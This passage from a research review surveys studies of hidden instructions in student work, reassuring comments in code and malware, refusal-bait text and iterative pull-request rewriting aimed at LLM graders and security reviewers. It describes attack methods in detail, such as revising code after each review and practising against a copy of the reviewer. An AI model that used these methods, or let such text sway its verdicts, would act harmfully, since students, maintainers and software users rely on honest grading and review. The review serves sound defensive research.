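The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fits this account, but the full set of models shows no clear pattern. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, had the highest role-play rate, and GPT-OSS-120B, one of the larger ones, had the second lowest. The study did not separately measure how well each model follows instructions, so it can't show that models better at this are more vulnerable. It also suggests that GPT-5 mini's rate may be low because its developer emphasized safety more in training, not because the model is worse at following instructions.

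Other findings on model size are also mixed. Maloyan and Namiot found smaller models more vulnerable. But in *GradingAttack* (2026), which tested graders on exam answers instead of code, role-play instructions succeeded 62% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 99% of the time on the 14-billion-parameter version.

The paper also reports a "C++ blind spot" in GPT-5, which raised its marks on 91.0% of C++ programs but only 62.1% of Python ones. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to C++ being wordier, which leaves more room for long comments that hide an instruction. But Java is also wordy and has much the same comment syntax, and GPT-5's rate there was 60.1%, the lowest of the four languages. Gemma 3 27B was most vulnerable on Python. Differences between the assignments, or in how far the original marks could rise, could explain the gap equally well.

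### Plain orders and newer models

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton experiment, tested newer models on written papers rather than code. The graders scored 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 longer research papers, from 0 to 10 on a rubric covering qualities such as structure and use of evidence. The researchers compared each original paper with six altered versions, which had either a one-sentence instruction or a long paragraph of instructions at the beginning, middle or end. Each grader scored every version ten times, for a total of roughly 40,000 gradings.

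Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the hidden instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The effect was almost zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and small for GPT-5.2, whether or not GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the longer research papers rose by more than 10 points when the instructions were at the beginning or in the middle, but instructions at the end had no effect.

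The older and smaller GPT-4o mini raised its scores by nearly 20 points on average. With this model, the long paragraph had up to six times the effect of the single sentence, and text at the end worked best. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports an effect of similar size from one forceful order in school essays. When the grader's prompt contained no protection, the order raised marks by 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2 points.

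These results are good evidence that some recent models resist direct orders in written work. They don't show that the same models would resist role-play in code, because Wanjura and colleagues tested only direct orders, and a model that resists those may still follow other types of instruction. In the withdrawn coursework study, GPT-4.1 mini resisted the bare demand but followed the other two types almost every time. Role-play in code succeeded against GPT-5 71.6% of the time, while GPT-5.2 barely responded to orders in essays. Those two results differ in model version, material and type of instruction, so the improvement can't be credited to the newer model alone.

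The graders also rarely mentioned the added text. The three newer model families did so in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, did so in 0.1%. This may be partly because the long version told the grader not to mention it. Graders mentioned the long version in 0.6% of trials and the short one in 2.3%. A teacher who reads only the grader's feedback would almost never learn that a student had tried to manipulate the mark.

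### False examples of marking

*Important You should give me full credits!* tested five graders on 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in four subjects. The researchers tried hand-written orders, orders that another model had refined over several rounds, and a less direct method that placed a set of 32 fabricated marking examples before the real answer. Each example showed a student answer receiving full marks, whatever its quality, with a short justification.

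Across all graders and methods, 56.9% of attempts raised the mark. This counts any rise, so some of it will be ordinary variation. Orders of both kinds raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks less than 10% of the time, but the fabricated examples raised them for more than half of the answers in two of the four subjects. Those examples need not contain any order. They resemble the genuine marked answers that many operators put in a grader's prompt to show the standard they want.

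In a setting closer to programming, Hajizada and colleagues tried six types of embedded instruction on the system that marks their students' notebooks, with its defences switched on. They wrote one weak answer to each of three questions and six altered versions of each answer. When GPT-4.1 did the marking, no altered version raised the mark. With GPT-4.1 mini, all six raised the mark on a regression question, by an average of 1 point out of 10, but none did on the other two questions. All six were compared with the same unaltered notebook, so one unusually low mark for that notebook could explain all six increases. A few altered versions scored lower than the original, and the researchers suggest the added text drew attention to the answer's weaknesses.

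### Why general resistance may not carry over

Much of the research on prompt injection concerns agents, which read web pages or emails and can then send messages or run commands. An attack usually has to make the agent do something the user didn't request, such as forward a private file. The model can detect that the action is unrelated to its task, and the software around it can block the action or require a person to confirm it.

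A grader that obeys a hidden instruction still only gives a mark, as the operator asked it to. Other software has no unusual action to catch, and an undeserved 90 looks the same as a deserved one. The notebook system, for example, accepts only answers in a fixed format with scores in the permitted range, and the answers in which GPT-4.1 mini awarded extra points met both rules. A student who cheats needs nothing more than a grading error, which is how Hajizada and colleagues describe the outcome, as opposed to a compromised system.

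Graders also have less freedom to ignore text. An agent looking up a delivery date can skip most of an email, but a grader has to read the whole submission closely and let it affect the verdict, even if delimiters mark it as untrusted. Training a model to ignore commands in untrusted text helps, as the Wharton results suggest, but it helps less against a false marking example, which contains no command.

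This argument implies that a model's resistance to injected instructions differs between working as an agent and grading, but none of these experiments measured both in the same model. The coursework experiments also tested no models newer than 2025. A developer's published score for resisting prompt injection in web browsing or email is therefore weak evidence about how its model would grade a program with a role-play comment at the top.

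## Do reassuring comments hide vulnerabilities from security reviewers?

Fixed, hand-written comments rarely hide vulnerabilities from LLM reviewers. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) added false assurances to 100 vulnerable programs and found no significant change in how often eight models detected the flaws. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) tested malicious scripts and found that 20 reassuring comments cut one model's detection rate from 90% to 67% but barely changed the average across seven models. Comments that an attacker adapts to a particular reviewer can be far more effective.

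Unlike an incorrect contest program, a vulnerable program usually works for ordinary users, and its flaw matters only when someone gives it hostile input. A reassuring comment can therefore claim that someone has already checked the risky line, or that another system blocks dangerous input before it gets there, without claiming that the program gives the right answers.

### One hundred short programs

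Thornton, a cybersecurity professional, wrote 50 programs in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. The programs are typically 15 to 60 lines long, and each contains one vulnerability. The vulnerabilities span 91 types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input such as a search box. Thornton made several versions of each program with identical code but different comments. The table describes the five versions that cover all 100 programs and gives the average detection rate of five commercial models for each version.

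| Version | What the comments contain | Flaws detected |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | Nothing | 93.0% |
| Accurate | A true description, including a warning about the flaw | 94.2% |
| Neutral | A general description that doesn't mention security | 93.4% |
| Misleading | A subtle misdescription, such as naming a safe technique that the code doesn't use | 91.2% |
| False clearance | An invented security review, or a claim that another system handles the danger | 92.6% |

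Three versions are more elaborate and cover only the first 30 programs. One has a detailed review record with named reviewers and a formal sign-off. Another surrounds the harmless parts with long, accurate comments and briefly dismisses the vulnerable part. The third cites real security standards to support a false technical argument.

The experiment had 9,366 trials, and some of them varied the instructions to the reviewer. The next table compares programs without comments to the same programs with comments that falsely clear them, under a standard request to find vulnerabilities. The last two columns count the flaws that each model detected in only one of the two versions. The last three models are open models that Thornton ran locally.

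| Reviewer | Detected, no comments | Detected, false clearance | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
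| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The changes range from a 4-point fall to a 5-point rise. None is significant under McNemar's test. The smallest p-value, about 0.22, is for DeepSeek Chat, which did better with the comments.

A test on a single model is weak evidence here. Thornton treats a 5-point loss as the smallest that would matter in practice. But if a model missed five more flaws out of 100 and found no new ones, the loss would not be statistically significant (p = 0.06).

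The combined counts are more convincing. The commercial models newly missed 14 flaws and newly found 13, a net loss of one detection in 473 comparisons. A result this even would be unlikely if the average loss were 3 percentage points or more, although the comparisons aren't fully independent because the models reviewed the same programs. The open models, which had far more room to get worse, newly missed 34 flaws and newly found 40.

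Thornton describes the 14 new misses as specific failures that the comments caused, but most could equally be random variation, since almost as many verdicts changed in the other direction. Random variation is a less likely explanation for one Java program, which has an authorization flaw spread over several steps. Three of the five commercial models missed the flaw when the program carried the false clearance.

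Comments that misdescribed one operation may have done slightly more harm than comments that falsely announced a security approval. They lowered detection for all five commercial models, by 1 to 4 points. Thornton doesn't report a paired test for these comments, and losses this small could be chance. But they do give a reviewer less reason for suspicion than an announced approval.

Accurate comments that pointed out the flaw also had little effect. They raised detection by no more than 3 points for any commercial model, so these reviewers don't seem to have relied much on comments of any kind. The choice of model mattered far more. Without comments, the open models missed 28% to 47% of the flaws and the commercial ones missed 4% to 11%. Four of the five commercial models missed a flaw that leaks secrets through the program's running time.

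### The apparent backfire

The three elaborate versions seemed to help the reviewers. Detection rates were 2 to 11 points higher with these comments than on the full set of uncommented programs, possibly because a comment full of security terms makes the model more likely to check for security problems.

The comparison is misleading because the first 30 programs were easier than the rest. They include no Java, the language in which the models missed the most vulnerabilities. The table separates the two effects for the four models with complete results.

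| Programs and comments | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, no comments | 95.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 89.0% |
| First 30, no comments | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| First 30, review record | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| First 30, distraction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First 30, technical argument | 96.7% | 100% | 95.6% | 96.7% |

On the same 30 programs, the comments made almost no difference. Thornton identifies this problem and attributes most of the apparent backfire to it.

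The same problem weakens Thornton's other conclusion, that sophisticated comments work no better than simple ones. Three of these models had already found every flaw in the easy programs, and a comment is most likely to matter when the reviewer is unsure. Thirty programs is also a small sample. Even if a model catches all 30, its true miss rate on similar programs could be as high as about 10%.

### What Thornton's score leaves out

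Thornton's software counted a flaw as detected if the model's reply contained at least one keyword for that type of flaw. This scoring could hide a real effect of reassuring comments. If a comment falsely states that SQL injection is impossible and the model repeats the claim, the reply contains the words "SQL injection" and could count as a detection.

Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because both versions are scored with the same keywords. But such errors are more likely when the comment supplies the words. Thornton checked 14 replies to the elaborate comments and found one that merely echoed the comment, which is compatible with a true rate from zero to about 21%. There is no corresponding figure for the false clearances. The main result could therefore fail to show a loss of a few points.

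The score also does not include the severity the model assigned to the flaw. Under merge rules like Cloudflare's, a comment that led the reviewer to lower a finding's severity could get the change approved, but Thornton's measure would show no effect.

The experiment also included no secure programs, so a model could list every possible flaw without being penalized for false alarms. It could report the flaw as a precaution even if it otherwise treated the comment as true. In a company where developers complain about false alarms, the same model might have to choose between reporting the flaw and accepting the comment.

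The result has other limitations. Thornton wrote all of the programs, and they are much simpler than most real projects. Thornton also confirmed that static analysis, which is rule-based software that searches code for known fault patterns without running it, can detect every flaw. Comments may be least able to hide flaws with such recognizable patterns. Thornton also didn't revise the comments after seeing how a model responded, whereas a determined attacker could.

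### Malicious scripts with up to 1,000 notices

Cloudflare's customers can run small programs, called Workers, on its servers, and the company uses language models to look for abuse. Its threat researchers began their study after finding the script with notices addressed to AI auditors. The notices described the script as a legitimate private project with only routine functions, and repeated such assurances in Spanish, Croatian, Estonian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

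Cloudflare tested seven models, which it does not name but divides into three frontier models and four cheaper ones. The researchers first put similar notices at the top of short script excerpts. Excessive safety claims raised detection in most of the cheaper models. A larger test used 100 complete scripts that Cloudflare's production rules had blocked as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for proxy or tunnelling traffic. The researchers scattered between 1 and 1,000 notices through each script, in five languages, and asked the models whether the script was malicious or benign. This test took 18,400 model calls.

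| Model | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68% | 67% | 75% |

With 20 notices, detection fell for two models, stayed the same for one and rose for four. The 23-point fall for the first cheaper model is too large to be random variation. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had without any, apparently because they treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. The language of the notices also made some difference, with the third cheaper model flagging 82% of scripts that had 1,000 notices in Russian and 68% of those that had 1,000 in English.

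Cloudflare reports no results on harmless scripts, so it isn't clear whether the first cheaper model was unusually good at finding malware or unusually likely to flag any script as malicious. The notices lowered its detection rate to about the average of the other models, so they may have reduced a tendency to flag too many scripts. The rises in detection rate at 1,000 notices are also hard to interpret, because a model that flags any file full of safety claims would flag harmless files too.

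### Comments or file size?

One of Cloudflare's main findings is a "bypass zone" in which a few subtle notices deceive models. When notices made up less than 1% of a file, the models detected 53% of the scripts, compared with 67% of the unmodified ones. When notices made up more than a quarter of the file, detection was about 98% or higher. Cloudflare concludes that such a large share of notices gives the attacker away.

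But these groups contain different scripts. Twenty notices totaling 10 KB would make up a sixth of a script that was originally 50 KB, but only about 0.25% of a 4 MB script. The group with less than 1% therefore contains a disproportionate number of large files, which the models usually missed whatever the comments said. Cloudflare's results by file size show this.

| Size of script | Number of scripts | No notices | 1 notice | 20 notices |
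|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting these rates by the number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 67% with no notices, 65% with one and 67% with 20. The comments had almost no overall effect when the comparison used the same scripts. File size alone could explain the 53% figure. If files over 3 MB made up half of the group with less than 1%, instead of a third as in the full set, detection in that group would be about 54% even if the notices had no effect.

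The size table also implies that, for the model whose detection fell to 67%, roughly 30 of the 33 misses were among the 46 scripts over 500 KB. With 20 notices, all the models together missed only about 1% of the scripts under 100 KB and none of those between 100 and 500 KB, so this model can have missed only about three of the 54 scripts under 500 KB.

This model could read at most 376 KB at once, the smallest limit of the seven, so it never read those larger scripts in full. The notices seem to have changed its verdicts, but mainly on files that it could read only in part. The other models' combined results on the larger scripts were no worse with 20 notices than without.

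Cloudflare's researchers tested the same scripts with and without comments, which can isolate the effect of comments. They didn't pad small malicious scripts with harmless code, so they can't separate the effect of size from possible differences in what the scripts do and how obvious the abuse is. They also had to shorten all 33 scripts over 3 MB, because even the largest limit was 2.8 MB. In some cases, this may have removed the malicious part before the model received the file.

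*CyberDual* (2026) provides a better test of volume, setting AI attackers against AI reviewers on real software. An attack counted as missed if an input that exploited the flaw still crashed the program after the review. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the same 143 attacks twice, catching 80% when it saw the full material and 90% when it saw a reduced view that led to the same final code. Extra material can therefore help an attacker even when it contains no claims about safety.

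### Comments found in real malware

Attackers have tried text aimed at AI reviewers since at least June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype with an embedded instruction that failed against the models the company tested. The security company Koi found a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, with an unused string that described the code as legitimate and tested. The string triggered Koi's scanner. StepSecurity found malicious Python packages with a more direct instruction to ignore the hidden code below and report the package as clean.

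Other attackers try to prevent the reviewer from reaching a verdict at all. In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help with building a nuclear weapon, in order to make an AI scanner refuse the whole file before it reported the malicious code. ESET also cites an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window.

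Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested another sample of this kind for the security company JFrog. Every version of Claude that Cohen tried refused to analyze it. Gemini refused when Cohen used its API but identified the malware when he used its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model identified both the malware and the planted text.

Cohen watched some of the blocked replies being generated and saw the model note the suspicious code before a separate safety filter deleted the answer. The malware still gets through if the surrounding software treats a missing answer as "nothing found", even though no false claim misled the model. Large numbers of reassuring comments can cause the same problem. With 1,000 notices, two of Cloudflare's frontier models sometimes refused or returned garbled text instead of a verdict.

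It isn't known how common such text is in source code. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text, but not source files. They found 43 attacks on other people's AI agents, or about one per 3.3 million items. The malware cases come mainly from security companies and are public because someone caught them. They are good evidence that attackers use the technique, but they provide little evidence of how often it succeeds.

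### Comments adapted to the reviewer

Thornton and Cloudflare both used prewritten comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that comments adapted to the detector succeeded far more often than a simple fixed comment, and more than 90% of the time against each of four LLM vulnerability detectors. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, likewise found that text optimized against a detector hides far more vulnerabilities than unoptimized text.

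Thornton's null result is therefore a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could do. But the high success rates don't apply to every reviewer. Sun and colleagues found GPT-5 mini much more resistant than the other five models they tested, although at least one of the edits they tried still hid 44% of the flaws the model had detected.

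## Can an author win approval through the pull request text or by resubmitting?

An author can win approval by changing the pull request text or by resubmitting revised code, and doing both works best. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker five attempts to get vulnerable code past Claude Sonnet 5. It succeeded on 8.2% of the vulnerabilities when it could change only the title and description, and on 20.8% when it could change only the code. When it could change both and reply to the reviewer, it succeeded on 44.0%.

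Most tests of comments leave out pull request text and resubmission. The author can use a pull request's title and description to explain why the change is needed. If the reviewer rejects it, the author can usually read the reasons and submit a new version.

### Telling the reviewer that the code is safe

The simplest way to test such an explanation is to keep the code fixed and change only the accompanying claim. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran this test in March 2026 in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*. *When AI Agrees Too Much*, the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues described earlier, is the revised version of that paper. Spinellis (2026), a co-author, announced in October that it would appear at the 2027 International Conference on Software Engineering.

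The researchers asked models whether a file was vulnerable, using either a neutral prompt or one asserting that the file did not contain the vulnerability. The table gives the March version's results for four models on the 247 vulnerable files. The last two columns count only answers that identified the real flaw, which the researchers checked by hand.

| Model | Flagged, neutral | Flagged, with assertion | Real flaw found, neutral | Real flaw found, with assertion |
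|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

All four models flagged far fewer files after the assertion. But DeepSeek V3 raised 106 fewer flags and found the real flaw in only nine fewer files, so most of the lost flags had been for something other than the real flaw. Gemini 2.0 Flash raised 40 fewer flags and also found nine fewer real flaws. The lost flags still matter because a flag raised for the wrong reason can block a dangerous change.

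A vaguer suggestion that the code was secure barely affected these two models, which flagged about 95% of the files, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate still fell to 14.6%.

These claims were in the reviewer's prompt, which a pull request's author normally can't edit. The March version also tested claims in the pull request itself, using 34 vulnerabilities that all four models had missed after the assertion. Each pull request restored the vulnerable code and described the change as a security improvement. GitHub Copilot recommended accepting six, gave mixed advice on another six, and warned against the other 22. A random sample would probably have produced fewer approvals, because the researchers chose cases that models found hard.

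### Claims the reviewer can't check

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) compared 15 types of pull request description in *SEVRA-BENCH*. They reversed 150 past security fixes from public projects, which restored the original vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote a title and description of each type for every change, making 2,250 malicious pull requests. Each change had the same code in all 15 versions.

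To save money and focus on harder cases, the researchers first gave the whole set to two cheap reviewers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano. They kept the 1,062 pull requests that at least one approved. Eight reviewers, including these two, then judged each remaining pull request once. The reviewers could read and search the project but not run the code, and their instructions did not mention security.

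Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 were the strongest reviewers, rejecting more than about 70% of the pull requests under every type of description. The weaker reviewers were the two cheap ones, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Grok Code Fast. The table compares some of the description types. The approval rate may be lower than 100% minus the rejection rate, since a review can also end without a verdict.

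| What the description does | Share of pull requests rejected |
|---|---|
| Says the team has already approved the change | Below 35% for weaker reviewers |
| Says another program's new version requires it | Below 35% for weaker reviewers |
| Says customers are suffering from an outage | 10% for Grok Code Fast, 80% for DeepSeek V4-Flash |
| Hides the change in a list of harmless edits that don't exist | 15% for Grok Code Fast |
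| Explains the change in dense jargon | 30–40% for Grok Code Fast and Kimi K2.5, over 90% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Says the change improves security | About half or more for weaker reviewers |

Melo and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to whether the reviewer can check the claim. When a description mentioned new security tests, GPT-5.4 nano often detected that the pull request contained none. When the description cited an earlier approval, the reviewer had no record to compare it with and often accepted the claim. Reviewers also accepted claims they could have checked with more work. Several approved the removal of a security check because, according to the description, other code provided the same protection, but they did not look for that code.

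Comparing verdicts on identical code gives the best evidence that the text caused these approvals. GLM-5 did worst when the description claimed an earlier approval. It rejected more than 80% of the changes it approved with that description when they had other descriptions. Some of these reversals will be random, because GLM-5 reviewed each version only once.

The screening makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. It removed 1,188 pull requests that both cheap reviewers had rejected, so each of the eight reviewers would probably have rejected a larger share of the full set. It also puts the two cheap reviewers at a disadvantage, because a pull request stayed in the set only if at least one of them had failed to reject it. The benchmark is better for comparing descriptions than for estimating how often malicious changes get through.

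In about a quarter of its reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 called the justification fabricated or described the pull request as an attempt at manipulation. GPT-5.5 did this in fewer than 1% of its reviews but was about as hard to fool. It used its tools heavily and rejected many changes because the description didn't match the code.

The author's identity can also influence a reviewer. SC Media reports that Manifold Security got a Claude-based reviewer to approve malicious code by making the code appear to come from a trusted developer. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work.

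### Rewriting the description after a rejection

Melo and colleagues tested only single attempts, but in the main attack by Mitropoulos and colleagues, the pull request's author could read each review and rewrite the description to answer it. In the revised version of their study, they tested 17 pull requests on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 16 on CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. Each pull request undid a past security fix.

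Claude Code also acted as the attacker. It wrote a commit message, code comments and a description arguing that the change was safe. If the reviewer rejected the pull request, the attacker revised only the description, up to ten times.

| Text with the vulnerable change | Approved by Claude Code | Approved by CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| First persuasive draft | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
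| After revisions based on reviews | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |

Revision therefore raised the number of approvals from 15 to 32 out of 33. When the researchers removed the description, commit message and comments from the final versions, the reviewers approved only the four changes they had also approved with neutral text. This is strong evidence that the text caused the other approvals.

The reviewers often adopted the attacker's argument. In the March version, one description offered a supposed mathematical proof that nobody could bypass the project's authorization checks, and the reviewer rated the change's security 10 out of 10. It had raised doubts about the first draft. When the researchers removed the description, it called the same change a critical concern.

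An author who makes more attempts is also more likely to win approval by luck, and two further experiments help separate luck from learning. In the first, the researchers took the 29 neutral pull requests that the reviewers had rejected and resubmitted each one ten times without changes. The reviewers approved only 18 of the 290 resubmissions, and these came from four of the pull requests.

The second experiment used the 17 pull requests that had failed as first drafts but succeeded after revision. The attacker wrote ten new drafts for each without seeing any reviews. At least one draft won approval for seven of the 17, but when the researchers had each successful draft reviewed five more times, none passed every time. The comparison favours revision because the researchers chose only pull requests on which revision had worked. The bias is slight, since revision had failed on only one of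 the 18 pull requests it was tried on.

The researchers checked that each change undid the fix, but they did not show that an attacker could exploit the result. Other code in the project might still have blocked an attack. The researchers also didn't test the descriptions on people, though they thought the texts in the March version would have made human reviewers suspicious.

### Fixing only what the reviewer found

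Gong and colleagues tested an attacker who can also change the code. They used 159 known vulnerabilities from 132 projects, each with an exploit (a test that triggers the harmful behaviour). The attacker first submitted a pull request that restored the vulnerable code, with a neutral description. If the reviewer rejected it, the attacker read the review and changed the code to address the complaint while trying to keep some form of the vulnerability.

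A separate AI agent then checked whether the new code was still exploitable. If it wasn't, the attacker had to revise it before submitting, without using up one of its five reviews. An attack succeeded only if the reviewer approved code that the agent had shown to be exploitable. One of the researchers also judged the approved versions and the genuine fixes without knowing which was which. Excluding two uncertain cases, the researcher agreed with the automatic results in 61 of 64.

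In one example, a program served files over the web from a single folder. The reviewer found that users could also reach neighbouring folders, and the attacker fixed that. The reviewer tested the fix, confirmed that it worked and approved the change, but users could still reach files outside the folder another way. In a second example, the reviewer objected to a search pattern that ran extremely slowly on certain inputs. The attacker replaced it with different code that was also slow, and the reviewer approved it without measuring the total running time.

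Gong and colleagues compared this attack with three earlier ones on the same vulnerabilities. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and both could run code.

| What the attacker could change | Learned from reviews | Success against Claude Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Title and description | Yes | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Title and description, five fixed types | No | 4.4% | 1.3% |
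| A comment beside the vulnerable code | Yes | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The second row uses the method of Mitropoulos and colleagues, which won approval for 32 of 33 changes in their study. The last row uses the method of Wu and Nita-Rotaru, whose adapted comments beat each of four detectors more than 90% of the time. Both methods did far worse in this experiment, where the reviewers were newer and could test the code, the attacker had only five reviews, and approval counted as success only if the code had a confirmed exploit. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the lower success rates.

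Text could still help when the attacker also changed the code. An attacker that could edit only the code had a 20.8% success rate against Claude Sonnet 5. The rate rose to 25.8% when it could also edit the description and to 22.6% when it could instead reply to the reviewer, but neither increase was statistically significant. When it could do all three, the rate rose to 44.0%, which was a significant increase. In one successful attack, the attacker fixed part of a flaw and claimed that existing code protected against the rest. The reviewer accepted this claim without tracing what that code checked.

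This kind of attack is inexpensive. The code-revision experiment against Claude Sonnet 5 cost $421 in model fees, or less than $3 per vulnerability. Refusals were a bigger obstacle than cost. GPT-5.5 usually refused to act as the attacker, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 instead and restarted it whenever it refused.

### What a detailed review gives away

To find out how much the reviews helped, Gong and colleagues repeated the code-revision attack while hiding parts of them from the attacker.

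| What the attacker saw | Successful attacks out of 159 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 | 11.9% |
| Verdict and location of the problem | 25 | 15.7% |
| Verdict, location and explanation | 33 | 20.8% |

With the full review, the attacker succeeded in all 19 cases where it had succeeded with the verdict alone, and in 14 more, a significant difference (p = 0.0001, McNemar's test). The two smaller steps in the table were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the location and how much from the explanation.

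The likely reason is that a bare rejection doesn't reveal which behaviour the reviewer noticed, so the attacker may change harmless code, or remove the vulnerability altogether and have to start again. A full explanation shows the attacker what to fix and, indirectly, what the reviewer has overlooked. Once the reported problem is gone, the reviewer may take the repair as evidence that the whole change is safe.

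Withholding a reviewer's explanations from everyone would also make it harder for honest authors to fix their patches. Gong and colleagues cite SWE-Review, an experiment in which coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The agents fixed 8% of the patches when they saw only the verdict and 21% when they also saw an explanation.

### Why one attempt gives only a lower bound

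An author who needs only one approval can resubmit until a review passes, so the success rate over several attempts is at least as high as the rate on the first, and it may be much higher. The code-revision attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 10 of the 159 vulnerabilities in the first round. The total rose to 22 after two rounds, 26 after three, 30 after four and 33 after five. Testing only one round would have given a false approval rate of 6.3% instead of 20.8%. The total was still rising in the last round, so the rate may be higher still for an author with more attempts.

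The increase could have happened even if the attacker learned nothing. If every attempt had an independent 6.3% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 28% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some vulnerabilities are much easier to spot than others. The evidence for learning comes from the comparisons in which the attacker had the same number of attempts but less information.

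A one-shot rate is a lower bound only for the same reviewer and the same kind of change. The rates from Melo and colleagues, for example, are not a lower bound for malicious pull requests in general, because the screening removed the ones that were easiest to reject. Not every real author would get five attempts, since a maintainer might notice a series of suspicious revisions and block the account.

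An author can avoid that risk by practising in private. Many open-source projects publish their reviewer's instructions, so an attacker can run a copy of the reviewer and submit only the final pull request to the project. That pull request must then pass again with the project's own reviewer, so it matters whether an approval is repeatable.

A test for this kind of author should therefore report the success rate after each attempt, which parts of the reviews the author saw, and how often an approved version passes when reviewed again. Results from a single attempt are an even weaker guide to what a model could learn in training, where it may receive a score for every answer over thousands of attempts.

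## Why do some graders resist and others not?

Misleading text has the most effect when a grader can't decide from the code alone, and when an attacker has tailored the text to that grader. Graders are misled partly because comments are usually honest, so using them usually improves grading. False statements can also make a model lose track of what the code does. These explanations fit many of the results, but the experiments differ in too many ways at once to show how much each difference matters.

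### When a comment should reassure a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer estimates a 30% chance that a change is defective, and the change has the comment "reviewed and safe". In this project, that comment appears on 20% of sound changes and 5% of defective ones. Out of 1,000 such changes, 700 are sound and 140 of those have the comment, while 300 are defective and 15 of those have it. Only 15 of the 155 changes with the comment are defective, so the reviewer is right to lower its estimate from 30% to about 10%.

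If a hostile author adds the comment to every defective change, it appears on 300 defective changes and 140 sound ones, and the probability that a change with the comment is defective rises to about 68%. The comment is now a reason for suspicion, even though its wording and the code have not changed.

Most projects would fall in between. If hostile authors always add the comment and everyone else uses it as before, the comment stops being reassuring once hostile authors write about 16% of the defective changes. A model reviewing a file is seldom told this proportion, or even whether the file came from a colleague or a stranger. Thornton suggests that models learn some scepticism in training because comments in real projects often don't match the code. One could equally argue that most of those comments are true, so models learn to rely on them. Thornton's experiment did not test either idea.

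A comment should also matter less when the code itself gives clear evidence. Suppose the reviewer rejects any change that is more than 50% likely to be defective, and it finds something suspicious in the code. If such a finding is 50 times as common in defective changes as in sound ones, the probability of a defect rises from 30% to 96%, and the comment from the honest project lowers it only to 84%. If the finding is just three times as common, the probability rises to 56%, and the comment lowers it to 24%. The comment reverses the verdict only when the evidence is weak. (This treats the comment and the finding as independent pieces of evidence.)

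### Do models use context this way?

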